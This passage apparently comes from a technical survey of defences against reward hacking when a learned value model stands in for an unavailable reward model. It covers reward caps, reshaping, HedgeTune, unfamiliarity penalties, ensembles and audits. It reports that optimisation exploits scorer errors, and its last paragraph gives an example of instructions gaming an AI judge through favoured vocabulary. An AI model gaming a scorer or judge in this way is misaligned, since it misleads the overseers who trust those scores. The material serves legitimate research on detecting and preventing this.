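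Wang, Lin and colleagues tried caps of 2 and 5 in the experiment with Qwen3-8B and ARGS. Both caps lowered the average reward but improved GPT-4's ratings at high strengths, and with a cap of 2 there was no sign of hacking at any strength tested. The cap applied to each token's score, so this protection weakens as the answer gets longer. A factor of 7.4 at each token compounds to about 485 million over ten tokens.

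Caps also work in best-of-n. In the example with broken answers, capping the values at 0.8 gives the broken answers the same value as the ordinary ones. If the software breaks ties at random, the chance of returning a broken answer goes back to 0.1%. A smooth curve that squeezes all values into a fixed range doesn't help here, because it leaves the ranking unchanged.

However, a cap hides real differences between good answers. In another test with Qwen3-8B, a value function trained on the original rewards raised the average reward from 2.95 to 3.10, while one trained on capped rewards raised it to only 2.96.

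Wang, Lin and colleagues got better results by reshaping the rewards before training the value function. They replaced each reward with

$$\tilde r = B\,\sigma\big(\alpha(r - m)\big)$$

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, α sets its steepness, and $m$ is a threshold for each prompt. Answers well above the threshold get almost $B$, and answers well below it get almost 0. The method sets $m$ to the average original reward that the guided policy would earn if the curve were a sharp step. It estimates this from ten sampled responses.

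The resulting value function reached an average reward of 3.37. GPT-4 rated its responses as good as or better than those from the ordinary value function in 64% of comparisons. The reshaping happens before deployment, so the deployed value function can run without a reward model. But the method relies on the original rewards to identify good answers correctly, so it can't fix the preference gap.

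### Limiting the selection

Moderate selection often helps and heavy selection can hurt, so a developer can look for the best amount. *HedgeTune*, an algorithm from Khalaf and colleagues, uses a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores to estimate how the average true reward changes with the amount of selection. It then finds the point where the slope is zero.

The amount of selection can be set by the number of samples in best-of-n, or by a temperature setting in *soft best-of-n*, which picks an answer with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda V}$, where $V$ is the answer's value, instead of always taking the highest. With $\lambda = 5$, three answers with values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 would have chances of 51%, 31% and 19%. At $\lambda = 0$ the choice is random, which is the right setting if selecting with the value model gives worse answers than choosing at random.

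In one test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the proxy misleading only for the highest-scoring 5%. With about 50 or more samples, soft best-of-n with the best λ achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n.

HedgeTune suits the substitution well because it needs the true scores only once, so a developer can calibrate it while the reward model is available and keep the setting afterwards. But the setting may be wrong for new kinds of prompts, and a zero slope can mark a low point as well as a peak. Plotting the whole curve is safer than relying on the single setting the algorithm returns. Hedging also doesn't change the value model's ranking, so it can avoid the damage from a bad ranking but can't find better answers.

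### Penalising unfamiliar answers

If errors are largest on unusual answers, a selector can mark those answers down. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on a policy's typical responses. The small network does this poorly on responses unlike those it trained on, so its error measures unfamiliarity. The selection score is

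$$\hat r(x,y) - \lambda\,\lVert P(x,y) - T(x,y) \rVert^2$$

where $T$ is the reward model's features, $P$ is the small network's prediction of them, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

They sampled 512 answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The small network had been trained only on responses to grade-school math problems from GSM8K. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Questions | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
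|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| Mixed reasoning (BigBench-Hard) | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the reward model alone reached 79.3% with fewer samples, then fell to 71.5% with more. On the harder tests, ignoring the reward model completely gave the best results, so the penalty helped there mostly because it avoided using a bad score.

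In one example, a question about the difference between two people's laundry, the reward model ranked a long, orderly but wrong solution first among 1,000 responses. The solution halved the wrong number, got 50 instead of 100, and left out the required answer format. With the penalty, it fell to 996th. Yu and colleagues suggest that the missing format made the response look unfamiliar. Part of the gain may therefore come from filtering out badly formatted answers, which a simple rule could also do.

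The method can also penalise excellent answers that are unusual. Larger versions of the small network reproduced the features more accurately but gave lower accuracy on GSM8K, probably because they could also reproduce the features of unfamiliar answers.

As published, the method runs part of the reward model on every answer. A developer without a reward model could try the value model's internal features instead, but Yu and colleagues didn't test this. A random network's features worked much worse, reaching at most 74.9% with 512 samples, compared with 81.0% for the reward model's features. The replacement features would therefore probably need to reflect the quality of an answer.

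### Combining several value models

An ensemble uses several separately trained value models instead of one. Suppose four value models give answer A 0.9 and a fifth gives it 0.2, while all five give answer B 0.7. Ranking by the average picks A, with 0.76, but ranking by the lowest value picks B. Subtracting the variance of the five values from their average also picks B, since A drops to about 0.68.

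Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested these rules on reward models, with a 7-billion-parameter model as the gold standard. Each ensemble had five small reward models trained on the same data, but with different random starting weights and data order. The researchers also flipped a quarter of the labels in some runs to imitate disagreement between human labellers.

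In best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, the gold score did not fall with the lowest-score rule or the variance penalty, but it did fall with averaging when labels were flipped. With 44-million-parameter reward models, the ensembles' final gold scores were about 30% higher than a single model's with clean labels and about 75% higher with flipped ones.

Reward hacking was harder to prevent with PPO, where the cautious rules reduced it but stopped it only when combined with a KL penalty of 0.01. With a single reward model, stopping it took a penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably reduced performance. So an ensemble alone may not prevent hacking in a search that drops the KL penalty.

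An ensemble of value models needs no reward model at inference. Disagreements between the value models may also be informative, because Shan and colleagues found that the accuracy of critics varied sharply between random seeds. But if the value models all learn from the same reward model, they will share its mistakes, and the ensemble can reduce only the prediction gap. It also can't detect prediction errors that all the value models share. If they started from the same weights, for example, they may extrapolate to finished answers in the same wrong way. A normal PPO run produces only one value model, so the developer has to plan for the others and pay to train and run them.

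### Auditing with the withheld scorer

The most direct safeguard is to measure the prediction gap while the scorer is still available. The measurement should use the answers that search or selection returns, since ordinary samples rarely contain the errors that optimisation finds. It should also be made at several optimisation strengths, so that any peak in the reward is visible.

For best-of-n, one pool of scored answers is enough to estimate the whole curve. Sort $N$ answers from the lowest value to the highest, and let $r_{(i)}$ be the true reward of the answer in place $i$. The average reward from picking the highest value among $n$ answers drawn from the pool is

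$$\sum_{i=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\; r_{(i)}$$

The fraction is the chance that answer $i$ has the highest value in a random group of $n$. Suppose four answers, ordered from lowest to highest value, have true rewards of 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2. The average true reward of the highest-value answer is about 0.43 in groups of one, 0.48 in groups of two, 0.38 in groups of three and 0.20 in the full group of four. A real audit would average this curve over many prompts.

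Tree search needs a fresh run at each setting, and detecting rare failures takes many runs. If a search returns a broken answer 1% of the time, an audit of 300 answers has about a 5% chance of missing the problem. The audit prompts should resemble those the system will face, and a developer who uses the audit to choose settings should keep other prompts for the final check.

How easily a developer can run the audit depends on why the scorer is missing. If a benchmark's rules forbid using the scorer during generation, the developer can run the audit on separate prompts. If the scorer needs an answer key, the developer can use training problems with known answers. If the scorer was an outside service that has changed or closed, the developer may no longer be able to measure the prediction gap.

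An audit can detect the preference gap only if it uses people or some other measure independent of the original scorer. Wahi reports that an automated revision of a model's instructions raised the share of its explanations that an AI judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revised instructions used vocabulary the judge favoured, but the model's precision at identifying defects hadn't changed.
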